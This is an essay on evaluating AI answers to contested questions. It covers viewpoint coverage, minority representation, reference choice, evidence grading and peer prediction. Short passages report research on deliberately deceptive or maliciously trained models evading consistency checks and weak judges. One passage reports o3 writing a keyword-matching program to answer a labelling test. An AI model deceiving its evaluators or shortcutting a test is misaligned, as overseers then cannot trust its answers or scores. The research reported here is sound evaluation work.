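With equal weights, the omission score also depends on how the evaluator divides opinion into positions, a problem Wu and Bodhwani point out for systems that combine several viewpoints. Suppose the evaluator splits A into "cap rents to keep homes affordable" and "cap rents to keep neighbours together", and the output includes both. The output now covers three of six positions, so omission falls from 60% to 50% although the output hasn't changed. Omission weighted by support stays at 25%.

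It makes sense to publish both figures, along with the size of the largest omitted position (15% for the output with A and B). Weighting positions equally in the score doesn't justify giving them equal space in the answer, which would create false balance.

### OvertonBench

The largest direct test of coverage asks people whether an answer represents them. The Overton window is the range of views that people regard as reasonable in public debate, and Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of it a model's answer covers. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three of 60 questions, on subjects from gun control to whether hard work is the best way to succeed. The test, called OvertonBench, works as follows:

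1. Participants write a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight models and rate how well each represents their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They vote on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. An algorithm groups participants who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint.
5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.
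6. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions.

The groups are based on how participants voted on one another's statements, so neither the researchers nor a language model had to decide which opinions belong together. The groups seem meaningful, since participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

After adjustment for question difficulty, the scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to just under 0.42 for DeepSeek V3 (the abstract gives the top of the range as 0.41). The typical answer therefore left out about 60% of the viewpoints. Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would explain, so the ranking of the others means little. Even when Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score reached only 0.69.

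Weighting viewpoints by support raised the average to 0.48. A model that covered just the largest viewpoint on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. On the question about trans rights, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each covered one of the three viewpoints, so their unweighted scores were the same. But Llama covered one held by 81% of participants, while DeepSeek covered one held by 17%.

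The scores are hard to interpret because some groups of participants are very small. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 groups. On the question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only one viewpoint, and its weight of 0.017 corresponds to one person. A view that one participant in 60 holds may not belong in an answer. Very small groups also make the scores noisy, because one generous rating can be enough for a viewpoint to count as covered.

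The threshold is hard to meet for larger groups because the test uses the average rating, while the paper's formal definition requires only that most of the people who hold a view feel represented. If six of ten members rate an answer 4 and the other four rate it 1, most feel represented, but the average is 2.8 and the viewpoint counts as omitted. The researchers suggest that varied ratings within large groups may explain why models so often missed the majority view.

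Models did not keep their places from one subject to another. On the 15 politically charged questions, o4-mini had the highest score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini was below average. (When a language model stood in for the human raters, the newer GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on the political questions.)

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings of political slant from an earlier study, in which people judged which of two answers leaned further towards one American party. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. One explanation is that a bland centrist answer avoids offending either party but represents hardly anyone's views. However, the comparison used only seven models and 15 questions,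 and with seven models a correlation this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

### Minority opinions in summaries of public comments

When a system summarises public comments, an evaluator can check the summary against every comment to see which ones it leaves out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did this for 18 models. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it, and the researchers trained a small scoring model on those ratings. The scoring model compared each summary with every opinion that went into it and gave a score from 0 to 1.

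The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented the people who answered yes less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on whether tariffs are good policy and was about 0.02 on how AI has changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 is large, since the 18 models' scores on the main benchmark spanned only 0.07.

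People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also searched for opinions that were unusual in meaning compared with others on the same side or theme. One participant, for example, thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen sets of the same size showed a gap of at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

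Fewer than one in ten of the opinions flagged by either definition met both. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something fairly ordinary, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". On tariffs, the search for unusual opinions took place within each side, so it often found rare reasons for a common position, and the models were leaving out reasons more than positions.

The scoring model could account for part of both gaps. Its scores correlated at only about 0.48 with human ratings, and it may detect unusual opinions in a summary less reliably than familiar ones. Ruling this out would require asking the people who hold those opinions whether the summary represents them.

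### Canada's consultation on AI

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) examined official summaries instead of experimental ones. The Canadian government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people for its national AI strategy. It sorted them with several language models, and staff reviewed the results at several stages. Mahajan compared the government's six-sentence summary on education and skills with responses from 2,496 people, and its six-sentence summary on safety and public trust with responses from 2,757 people.

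Each person's coverage score is the similarity in meaning between their response and the closest sentence in the summary. The official summaries averaged 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. As a baseline, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their responses as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. These random summaries averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so the official ones scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower.

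That comparison is less damning than it sounds. Participants' responses resemble each other in style as well as content, and they can be much longer than one sentence of official prose. The gaps are also only about two standard deviations of the random draws, which would normally correspond to a p-value near 0.02, but the paper reports one below 0.001.

Mahajan classifies people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, which makes 16.9% of people excluded for education and 15.3% for trust. About 16% of scores in any bell-shaped distribution fall below that line, however good the summary is, so these totals are almost useless for judging the summary. The differences in exclusion between groups of similar responses are more informative.

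| Topic | Group of responses | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
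| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion falls mainly on people who criticise or reject AI. Most rows in the table support this, but two do not. Sceptics of AI in education faced almost no exclusion, while half of those who wanted transparency and regulation, which is not a radical position, fell below the threshold for exclusion.

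The similarity measure may explain the sceptics' result. Such measures often score "AI belongs in classrooms" and "AI doesn't belong in classrooms" as similar, because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. A summary that endorsed AI in schools could appear to cover people who oppose it. The group labels are also rough, because a language model chose them from ten responses per group. Mahajan removed the responses in French before the analysis, so the audit can't show how well the summaries represented French-speaking Canadians.

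### Speakers in the European Parliament

Parliamentary debates have named speakers, so an evaluator can check whether a summary credits each view to the right person. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Five models summarised the debates. Another model then reconstructed what each summary attributed to each speaker, including their position, arguments and proposals. The researchers scored how similar each reconstruction was to the original speech.

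An invented debate illustrates the need to score summaries speaker by speaker. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A common similarity measure gives a faithful summary 0.79, a summary that omits Ringo 0.71 and a harmless paraphrase 0.62. Scoring the same summaries speaker by speaker gives 0.77, 0.51 and 0.56, which puts the paraphrase slightly above the summary that omits Ringo.

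When the models summarised a whole debate in one step, speaking order had a strong effect. The table gives the scores that the paper's regression predicts for the opening, middle and closing speakers. In the multi-step version, the model summarises each speech, combines all the positions, all the arguments and so on, and then writes the summary.

| Model | One step: opening, middle, closing | Several steps: opening, middle, closing |
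|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |

When working in one step, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the opening speaker far better than the middle one. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, both small models, often omitted middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias. Working in several steps reduced it, but for the Claude models part of the reduction came from representing the opening speaker less well. With several steps, Phi-4 represented all speakers almost equally but poorly, so evaluators should report how well speakers are represented as well as the gaps between them.

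Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may already have lost some content, since translators often worked through an intermediate language. The similarity measure may also be less accurate for such languages, and the study can't separate these causes.

The Claude models' summaries represented left-of-centre parties more completely than other parties. Cunningham and colleagues traced this mainly to omission. The models left out more of what other parties' speakers said, but didn't noticeably distort it. For Phi-4, a similar bias became measurable only after the several-step method reduced the effect of speaking order.

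The study measures omitted speakers rather than omitted positions. If eight of 25 speakers make the same case for a directive, a good summary might name one or two of them. The rest would score close to zero, even though the reader has learned their position. These omissions matter to a citizen who wants to know how her own representative argued, but mostly not to someone who wants to understand the debate.

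### Matching the shares of opinion

A system can also aim to express each opinion in proportion to how many people hold it. Researchers call this distributional pluralism and measure it over many answers. In the rent cap example, a system would match the public if 50% of its answers argued for A, 25% for B, and so on down to 3% for E. Each answer would still argue for only one of the five positions, so a person who read a single answer would miss 80% of them.

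Conversely, a system that lists all five positions every time omits none, but each position makes up 20% of its mentions. The usual measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Here it is (30 + 5 + 5 + 13 + 17) ÷ 2, or 35 percentage points.

A system's distribution of answers can be close to people's and still omit a position. Wu and Bodhwani describe a case in which people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, while a system splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between the two distributions is only 10 points, but the system never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

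A system can match a whole population exactly and still be wrong about every group in it. Take two groups of equal size and a question with two options. In the first group 80% choose option A, and in the second 20% do, so half of all people choose A. A system that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also gets 50% overall, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If the first group were tenants, the second landlords, and option A a rent cap, the system would report that most landlords want the cap and most tenants don't.

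An evaluator can catch this error by scoring each group separately, if the survey has enough people in each. Researchers have done little of this so far when measuring coverage of viewpoints. Of the 29 papers that met the literature survey's strictest criteria, four measured such coverage, and all four used a whole population as the reference.

High coverage does not guarantee that each perspective gets a representative share of the answers. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from human reviews of 100 books by what they discussed, then measured how often models' reviews of the same books fell into each group. Some models covered nearly the full range but raised the rarer points much less often than people did. Reviews of novels are a mild test, but if the same pattern held on a policy question, a minority position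 would count as covered while appearing in only a few of a thousand answers.

### People who can't speak for themselves

All the references so far come from people who wrote, voted or answered a survey. Young children, people not yet born and animals can't do any of these. OvertonBench includes questions about whether domestic abusers should lose custody of their children and whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time. Its participants could rate only whether the answers represented their own views. An answer on custody could therefore get full coverage without mentioning what happens to the child.

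Weighting by support makes this worse. Suppose a city debates a rent cap that will shape its housing for 40 years, and the evaluator adds future residents to the five positions as a sixth entry. They have answered no survey, so their support is 0% and leaving them out doesn't affect the omission score. With equal weights, leaving them out adds one omission in six. If the evaluator weights by the number of people affected, and the policy will affect three million future residents and one million current ones, future residents get 75% of the weight, more than all current residents combined. It is better to report omissions of this kind separately than to let the choice of weights determine how much they count.

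The evaluator also has to score statements about interests, because some stakeholders hold no position. A two-year-old has no view on rent control but has an interest in a warm home and in not moving every year. An answer can state that interest and the evidence about it, including checkable claims such as "frequent moves can disrupt a child's schooling." The statement "Children want rent control" fails on validity because it attributes a position to people who don't hold one.

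Many older children can say what they want if asked, so leaving teenagers out of a reference on school policy is usually a choice about whom to survey. For younger children, the evaluator can consult parents, teachers or a children's ombudsman. For future people, the evaluator can consult an official such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who presses public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. These proxies have their own interests. For example, a parent who rents may sincerely believe that a rent cap is good for her children partly because it is good for her.

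Proxies for the same stakeholder can also disagree. In the rent-control debate, both sides claim to speak for the young. Supporters argue that rent control lets children stay at the same school, while opponents argue that it discourages building, leaving too few flats for those children when they grow up. An answer that includes only one of these mentions children but omits the other argument made on their behalf.

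Future people raise a further difficulty, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A policy that changes where people live also changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. A particular person born in 2060 might never have existed under a different policy, so nobody can say that person would have been better off under it. An AI system's answer can avoid this problem by describing the conditions that a city's residents will face in 2060, whoever they are, such as the number and cost of homes.

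## Ground truth for contested questions

Most of the scores described so far compare an output with a reference. On a contested question, people also disagree about which reference to use, and this leads to a short argument against scoring such answers at all:

1. An evaluator needs a reference to score an answer.
2. On a contested question, every available reference suits some parties better than others.
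3. So anyone who scores answers to contested questions takes a side.

If an evaluator scores answers to "Does rent control help tenants?" against the views of a panel of economists, answers that stress lost housing supply will do well. If the evaluator uses a survey of current tenants instead, answers that stress lower rents and greater security will probably do better.

Even a better scoring formula needs a reference to score against. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends proper scoring rules from probabilities to written text. A language model breaks a reference text into points and checks whether the scored text agrees with each one. The test scored students' reviews of classmates' homework against the instructor's reviews. A contested question has no equivalent of the instructor, and each side would supply a different reference text.

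### Describing a dispute without settling it

The main reply is that an evaluator can often establish the state of a disagreement without resolving it. For example, one team found that Catalonia's rent cap reduced the supply of homes, and another didn't. An evaluator can verify that the teams reported these results without knowing whether the cap reduced supply. Supporters and opponents of the cap can both accept that description, and an answer that omits either team's result misrepresents the research, whichever team is right.

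The reply is weaker when people dispute who belongs in the count. Take an invented panel of 40 economists, 4 of whom (10%) support a proposed rent cap. If the evaluator adds 40 urban planners, 24 of whom support the cap, the share rises to 35% (28 of 80), although nobody has changed their mind. Opponents of the cap may object that planners aren't trained to estimate effects on supply, and supporters may answer that economists aren't trained to judge what displacement does to a neighbourhood. To settle that argument, the evaluator would need a standard for who counts as an expert, which people could also dispute.

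People who accept a panel's members can also disagree about how divided it is. In the 2012 poll on rent limits and affordable housing, the majority was 80% of all the economists, or 97% of those who took a side. Calling a question open is not neutral either. A 1969 benchmark that rewarded the answer "experts disagree about smoking" would have served the tobacco companies' interests.

An evaluator who names a community can describe its opinions without deciding who is right, but still chooses whose opinions to count. This choice doesn't affect every score. For example, "Economists unanimously support rent control" is false whether or not the reference community includes planners. Scoring the same answers against two reference communities shows which scores depend on the choice.

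### Eight kinds of reference

| Reference | What it establishes | What it leaves out | Cost | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | What happened | Values, and what another policy would have done | Low, after a wait | Rarely changes once known |
| Expert panel | What the chosen experts think | Other disciplines and most of the people affected | Moderate | Needs new votes as research appears |
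| Graded evidence review | How well research supports a claim | Values, and questions with little research | Very high | New studies can overturn it |
| Population survey | How many people choose each answer | Non-respondents, outsiders and usually reasons | Moderate to high | Can change within months |
| Spread of annotators' labels | How a pool of annotators divides | Everyone outside the pool | Rises with the labels per item | Changes with language and opinion |
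| Planted disagreement | That the supplied documents conflict | Real supporters and their reasons | Low | Stays valid, but models may memorise it |
| Debate corpus | That someone has made an argument | How many people accept it | Low | Misses new arguments |
| Judgement of the people represented | Whether they feel represented | People nobody recruited | High | New answers need new ratings |

Forecasting tests use outcomes because they are the least disputed of these references. But outcomes rarely settle policy arguments. If rent growth slows after a city adopts a rent cap, an opponent can say it would have slowed anyway.

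A reference written by one expert can be incomplete even on a technical question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and language models assessed research papers on microbes that cause cancer. The experts generally named different but complementary limitations of the papers, and for one test the researchers combined three experts' answers into one reference. The models mostly named the same limitations, so adding models would have been a poor substitute for adding experts.

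The people an answer describes are the best judges of whether it represents them, and OvertonBench relies on its participants to make that judgment. Their ratings don't establish accuracy, because a landlord may feel well represented by an answer that repeats his mistaken belief about the law.

### Graded evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, labels many of its findings with a confidence level from very low to very high. The level depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Roughly, a claim is uncertain when the evidence is weak and contested when experts disagree. But a little evidence that all points the same way and a lot of conflicting evidence could both lead to "medium confidence". An evaluator who wants to know whether a claim is contested therefore needs the separate ratings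 for evidence and agreement.

Medicine has a similar scale called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses levels for faults such as bias, imprecision or conflicting results. A "low" grade on its own doesn't show whether the studies conflict or are just small.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that uses GRADE. The models received the studies behind each conclusion and had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under a treatment, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there were too few data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions. The models did worst when the reviewers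 had called an effect uncertain, and often chose a more definite answer.

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers 92% of the time when every study agreed with their conclusion and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models struggle to judge the quality of evidence. However, they decided which studies agreed by checking whether DeepSeek V3 itself reached the reviewers' answer from each study alone. Part of the gap therefore shows only that the model does better on questions whose studies it already interprets as the reviewers did.

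Such references are slow to produce, since a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average. Polzak and colleagues also had to exclude reviews with more than 12 references, so their test provides little evidence about large bodies of research.

A strong grade doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) includes 395 medical reversals, which are standard practices that a randomised trial later overturned. A benchmark written before such a trial might have rewarded a system for stating flatly that the practice worked. If nobody updated the benchmark, it would later penalise a system whose answer reflected the trial's result.

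The study also illustrates a risk of merging different scales. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades a service I when the evidence is insufficient, and D when it is at least moderately certain that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. The study converts both grades to "very low" support. The claim that the service helps does have little support in both cases, but a reader should be told "nobody knows" for an I and "it probably doesn't help" for a D. Only 19 of the study's 20,611 graded claims have a D, so this hardly affects its results.

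Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters to grade the evidence for medical claims, and they did no better than chance. Newer commercial models did better in the cancer study, where most of their ratings were within one level of the expert consensus. Systems can also be too cautious. In *CalBrief* (2026), a method for matching the strength of research conclusions to the evidence downgraded 59 of the 61 conclusions that the reference rated as moderately supported. It often penalised them for lacking evidence from real-world use, even when they made no claim about such use.

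### Testing models against the IPCC

In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) tested whether models could identify the confidence levels the IPCC had assigned to its statements. They collected 8,094 sentences from three reports, removed the confidence labels, and asked models to supply the missing labels for a sample of 300. GPT-4 had the best accuracy, 47%, after seeing four labelled examples. Random guessing among the four levels would score 25%, and three people without climate expertise scored 36%. All three models tested tended to overstate confidence in statements the IPCC had labelled low or medium.

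Memorization may explain some of this success. The models distinguished the levels about twice as well in the report published before GPT-3.5's training cutoff as in the two later reports. But the reports also cover different topics, so this isn't conclusive.

The same researchers tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 48.7%, hardly better than GPT-4 two years earlier. A much smaller model trained on other ClimateX sentences scored 53.7%, which suggests that models can partly infer the answer from the wording. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 sentences at once, it wrote a program that scored 40.7% by assigning confidence levels by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely".

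With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute the gain to better access to evidence, but they don't rule out that the searches found the original sentences in the IPCC's reports, which are online with the labels attached. A model that looks up an expert body's rating is useful to a reader, but that doesn't show it can assess the evidence on a question no expert body has rated.

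The paper's main conclusion is that longer reasoning makes models less accurate and more overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% without reasoning, up to 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more, and 41.7% again with the maximum. Each figure is based on 300 sentences and has a margin of error of five to six points, so much of this variation could be chance. A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's ratings of how likely substances and other exposures are to cause cancer. Accuracy on that test fell from 66.9% to 62.4% when the model reasoned before answering.

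### Planted conflicts and debate sites

An evaluator can plant a disagreement by editing documents so that they conflict, for example by changing a figure in one of two reports. The evaluator then knows which conflict a good summary should mention. According to Polzak and colleagues, an earlier test, ClashEval, altered values in this way to see whether models trusted a source over their own knowledge. ElephantBench instead uses conflicts that already existed in web documents. An altered figure has no supporters or reasons behind it, so planted conflicts test whether a system notices a contradiction more than whether it represents a dispute fairly.

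Real arguments are easy to collect from debate websites. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a site where users list points for and against a proposition. It matched each argument with related Reddit comments, which GPT-4o used to write five longer versions of the argument in a more natural style. Human raters checked 100 of these versions and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original argument.

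Models then had to count the opinions in a mixed passage, match a longer version to its original argument, or identify a passage's overall stance. They tended to count too many opinions and to misread passages that conceded a point before opposing it.

*PERSPECTRA* contains 373 arguments for and 389 against, but this nearly even split doesn't show how many people hold each view. The debate site Kialo lists arguments on whether everyone in the United States should have a right to basic healthcare, including that it would save lives and that it could cause a shortage of doctors. An evaluator can use such a list to check which arguments an answer covers, but using it to decide how much weight each side deserves could produce false balance.

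### Scoring against a spread of labels

Researchers often treat the majority's label as the truth when annotators disagree. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this makes standard calibration scores misleading on questions where people genuinely differ.

Suppose 100 people judge whether each of ten jokes is offensive, and every time 70 say yes and 30 say no. One system matches these shares by giving "offensive" a probability of 70% for each joke. Scored against the majority label, which is always "offensive", it has an accuracy of 100% and a confidence of 70%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. Another system gives "offensive" a probability of 100% every time and gets an ECE of 0, although it misrepresents the judgments of 30 people on each joke.

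Baan and colleagues propose comparing the system's probabilities on each item with the share of annotators who chose each option. Their main measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 for the first system and 0.30 for the second. They also propose looser measures that compare how divided each distribution is and whether both rank the options in the same order.

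The test of this argument used about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hypothetical system whose probabilities exactly matched the share of people choosing each answer had an ECE of 0.25, while a real language model had a lower, and so better, ECE of 0.14. A standard adjustment to the real model's probabilities cut its ECE to 0.03 but lowered its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have thought the problem nearly solved. The pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the two measures would probably differ less on ordinary data.

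DistCE needs many labels per item. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, which is correct when the evaluator knows the full distribution of labels. But with only one label per joke, DistCE becomes the absolute difference between the reported probability and that label, which rewards exaggerated probabilities.

The shares also measure opinion rather than truth. If 70% of people believe that a rent cap lowered supply, a system that therefore reports a 70% chance that it did is reporting the claim's popularity instead of the strength of the evidence. Label distributions are a good reference for how people interpret a sentence or what they value, but a poor one for factual questions outside the annotators' knowledge.

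Later researchers have applied the idea to opinion surveys. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and reference population, which gave 38 entries because some papers fit more than one category. In 18 entries, the aim was to match the share of people who give each answer, most often by country or region. A survey's sample size limits how finely an evaluator can divide a population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points on an evenly split question, but a group of 50 within it has a margin of about 14 points.

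### Checking consistency without a reference

Some errors are detectable without knowing the truth. Suppose a system gives a 90% chance that rents will slow next year and, when asked separately, a 30% chance that they won't. The two probabilities add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong. Lowering each by 10 points would improve the system's score whatever happens:

| Stated probabilities | Total squared error if rents slow | Total squared error if they don't |
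|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.08 | 1.28 |

An evaluator can test whether a system holds both sides of a contested question to the same standard. For example, the evaluator writes two versions of a rent control study that differ only in their results, and asks the system to rate the method in each. If the system gives a better rating to the version that finds harm, it is judging the method by the study's conclusion. Forethought has proposed similar tests that swap the company or ideology.

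A system can pass consistency checks and still be wrong. For example, it might give an event an 80% chance of happening and a 20% chance of not happening when the true chance is 50%. Khan and Prithula point out in their technical report, *The Age of Epistemic Phishing*, that many consistency checks assume false claims will vary when the question is repeated or reworded. A deliberately deceptive system may give the same false answer every time.

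Khan and Prithula applied their method, which uses seven kinds of follow-up question, to statements by Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 about their own design and data practices. Claims to be transparent often proved inconsistent under questioning, while refusals to disclose information were more consistent. That may be partly because a refusal contains very little that a later answer could contradict.

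### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people by comparing their answers with other people's. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. As *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

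An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. Suppose 40% of researchers say that a cap reduced supply and 60% say it didn't, but all predicted a split of 25% yes and 75% no. Those who said yes score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and those who said no score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

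Honesty is the best strategy because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. People who believe that the cap reduced supply usually expect that view to be more common than other people do. A person's real opinion is therefore the one most likely to be more common than the group predicts. The argument assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and updates them rationally.

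*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites Prelec's finding that the advantage of answering honestly shrinks towards zero under either of two conditions. One is that people already know how opinion is distributed, as economists might after a well-publicised poll on rent control. The other is that people give the same answer for different reasons, as tenants who oppose a rent cap may. Many contested questions meet at least one condition.

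*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after seeing model B's answer. Model B earns the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first. If its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, model B earns ln(0.50 ÷ 0.20) = 0.92.

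The expert can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues report that rewards from an expert with 135 million parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training. In their tests, ordinary LLM judges did worse than random guessing at assessing deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

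The first proof that honesty is rewarded assumes that the participants and experts start with the same beliefs. A second proof relaxes this assumption, but requires many participants and experts whose beliefs are a representative sample of one population. In both proofs, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true.

### When errors are shared

Peer prediction can reward a shared mistake. Suppose nine of ten models have learned the same misconception and the tenth gives the correct answer. All ten predict that 60% of the models will give the wrong answer and 40% the correct one. Each of the nine then scores ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.41, while the tenth scores ln(0.10 ÷ 0.40) = −1.39.

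Language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. But for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

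Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much this matters for panels of LLM judges. The average correlation between the errors of their ten judges was 0.21. For *n* judges whose errors all have the correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which gives about 3.5 for this panel. As more such judges join, the figure approaches 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8, so even a thousand of them would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better when a proper calculation didn't.

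Groups of models can still be useful. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a study in which the median forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that combining different models improves accuracy only to the extent that it reduces shared errors. If ten models all produce the claim that Catalonia's rent cap reduced supply, the claim may come from the same paper in their training data. Human experts can share errors too, as when most geologists rejected the idea that continents move.

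### Scoring the rent-control answer three ways

An evaluator can see how much the choice of reference matters by scoring the assistant's rent-control answer against published studies, a panel of economists and a survey of city residents. The study counts below are real, but the panel and survey percentages are invented because the polls discussed earlier didn't ask about these claims. The forecast in sentence 2 is left out because it can only be checked against next year's rents.

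The evaluator accepts a claim stated without hedging if at least 80% of the studies or respondents support it. The San Francisco figure does not meet this threshold when judged against the studies because it is based on one indirect estimate.

| Flat claim | Published studies | Panel (invented) | Residents (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled rents fall | 86% (56 of 65) | 95% | 85% |
| San Francisco's rents rose by 5% | One indirect estimate | 60% | Not asked |
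| Catalonia's cap shrank supply | 50% (1 of 2) | 85% | Not asked |
| Sitting tenants stay longer | Supported | 95% | 90% |
| Developers build less | 69% (11 of 16) | 95% | 45% |
| Staying put matters more than efficiency | Can't answer | 35% | 70% |
| Unwarranted flat claims | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The answer's false certainty rate is almost twice as high when measured against the studies as when measured against the panel. No claim fails against all three references. The Catalan claim passes against the panel because economists who have read neither paper may still expect a rent cap to reduce supply. The studies are the better reference for an effect measured in one place, and they conflict.

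For the value judgement, the residents are a better reference than the economists, and the studies can't serve as one. If the evaluator uses the residents for that claim and the studies for the other five, four of the six flat claims are unwarranted (67%), a higher share than under any single reference. The survey leaves out people who would like to move to the city, one of the groups missing from the assistant's answer.

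The results also depend on the 80% threshold. At 65%, the claim about developers passes against the studies and the value judgement passes with the residents. The rates become 40% for the studies, 33% for the panel and 25% for the residents, so the answer now scores best with the residents.

### What a benchmark should disclose

Readers can't interpret a score on a contested question without knowing where the reference came from. A benchmark should publish at least the following:

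- The label for each dispute (its type, reference community, distribution of opinion and date), with the exact question people answered.
- How the evaluator chose the members of the community, and which relevant groups are missing.
- When someone will next check the reference. For a medical benchmark, a new trial might prompt an earlier check.
- The rule that separates settled claims from contested ones, with results for at least one other threshold.
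- The claims that the reference couldn't cover and how the score treats them.
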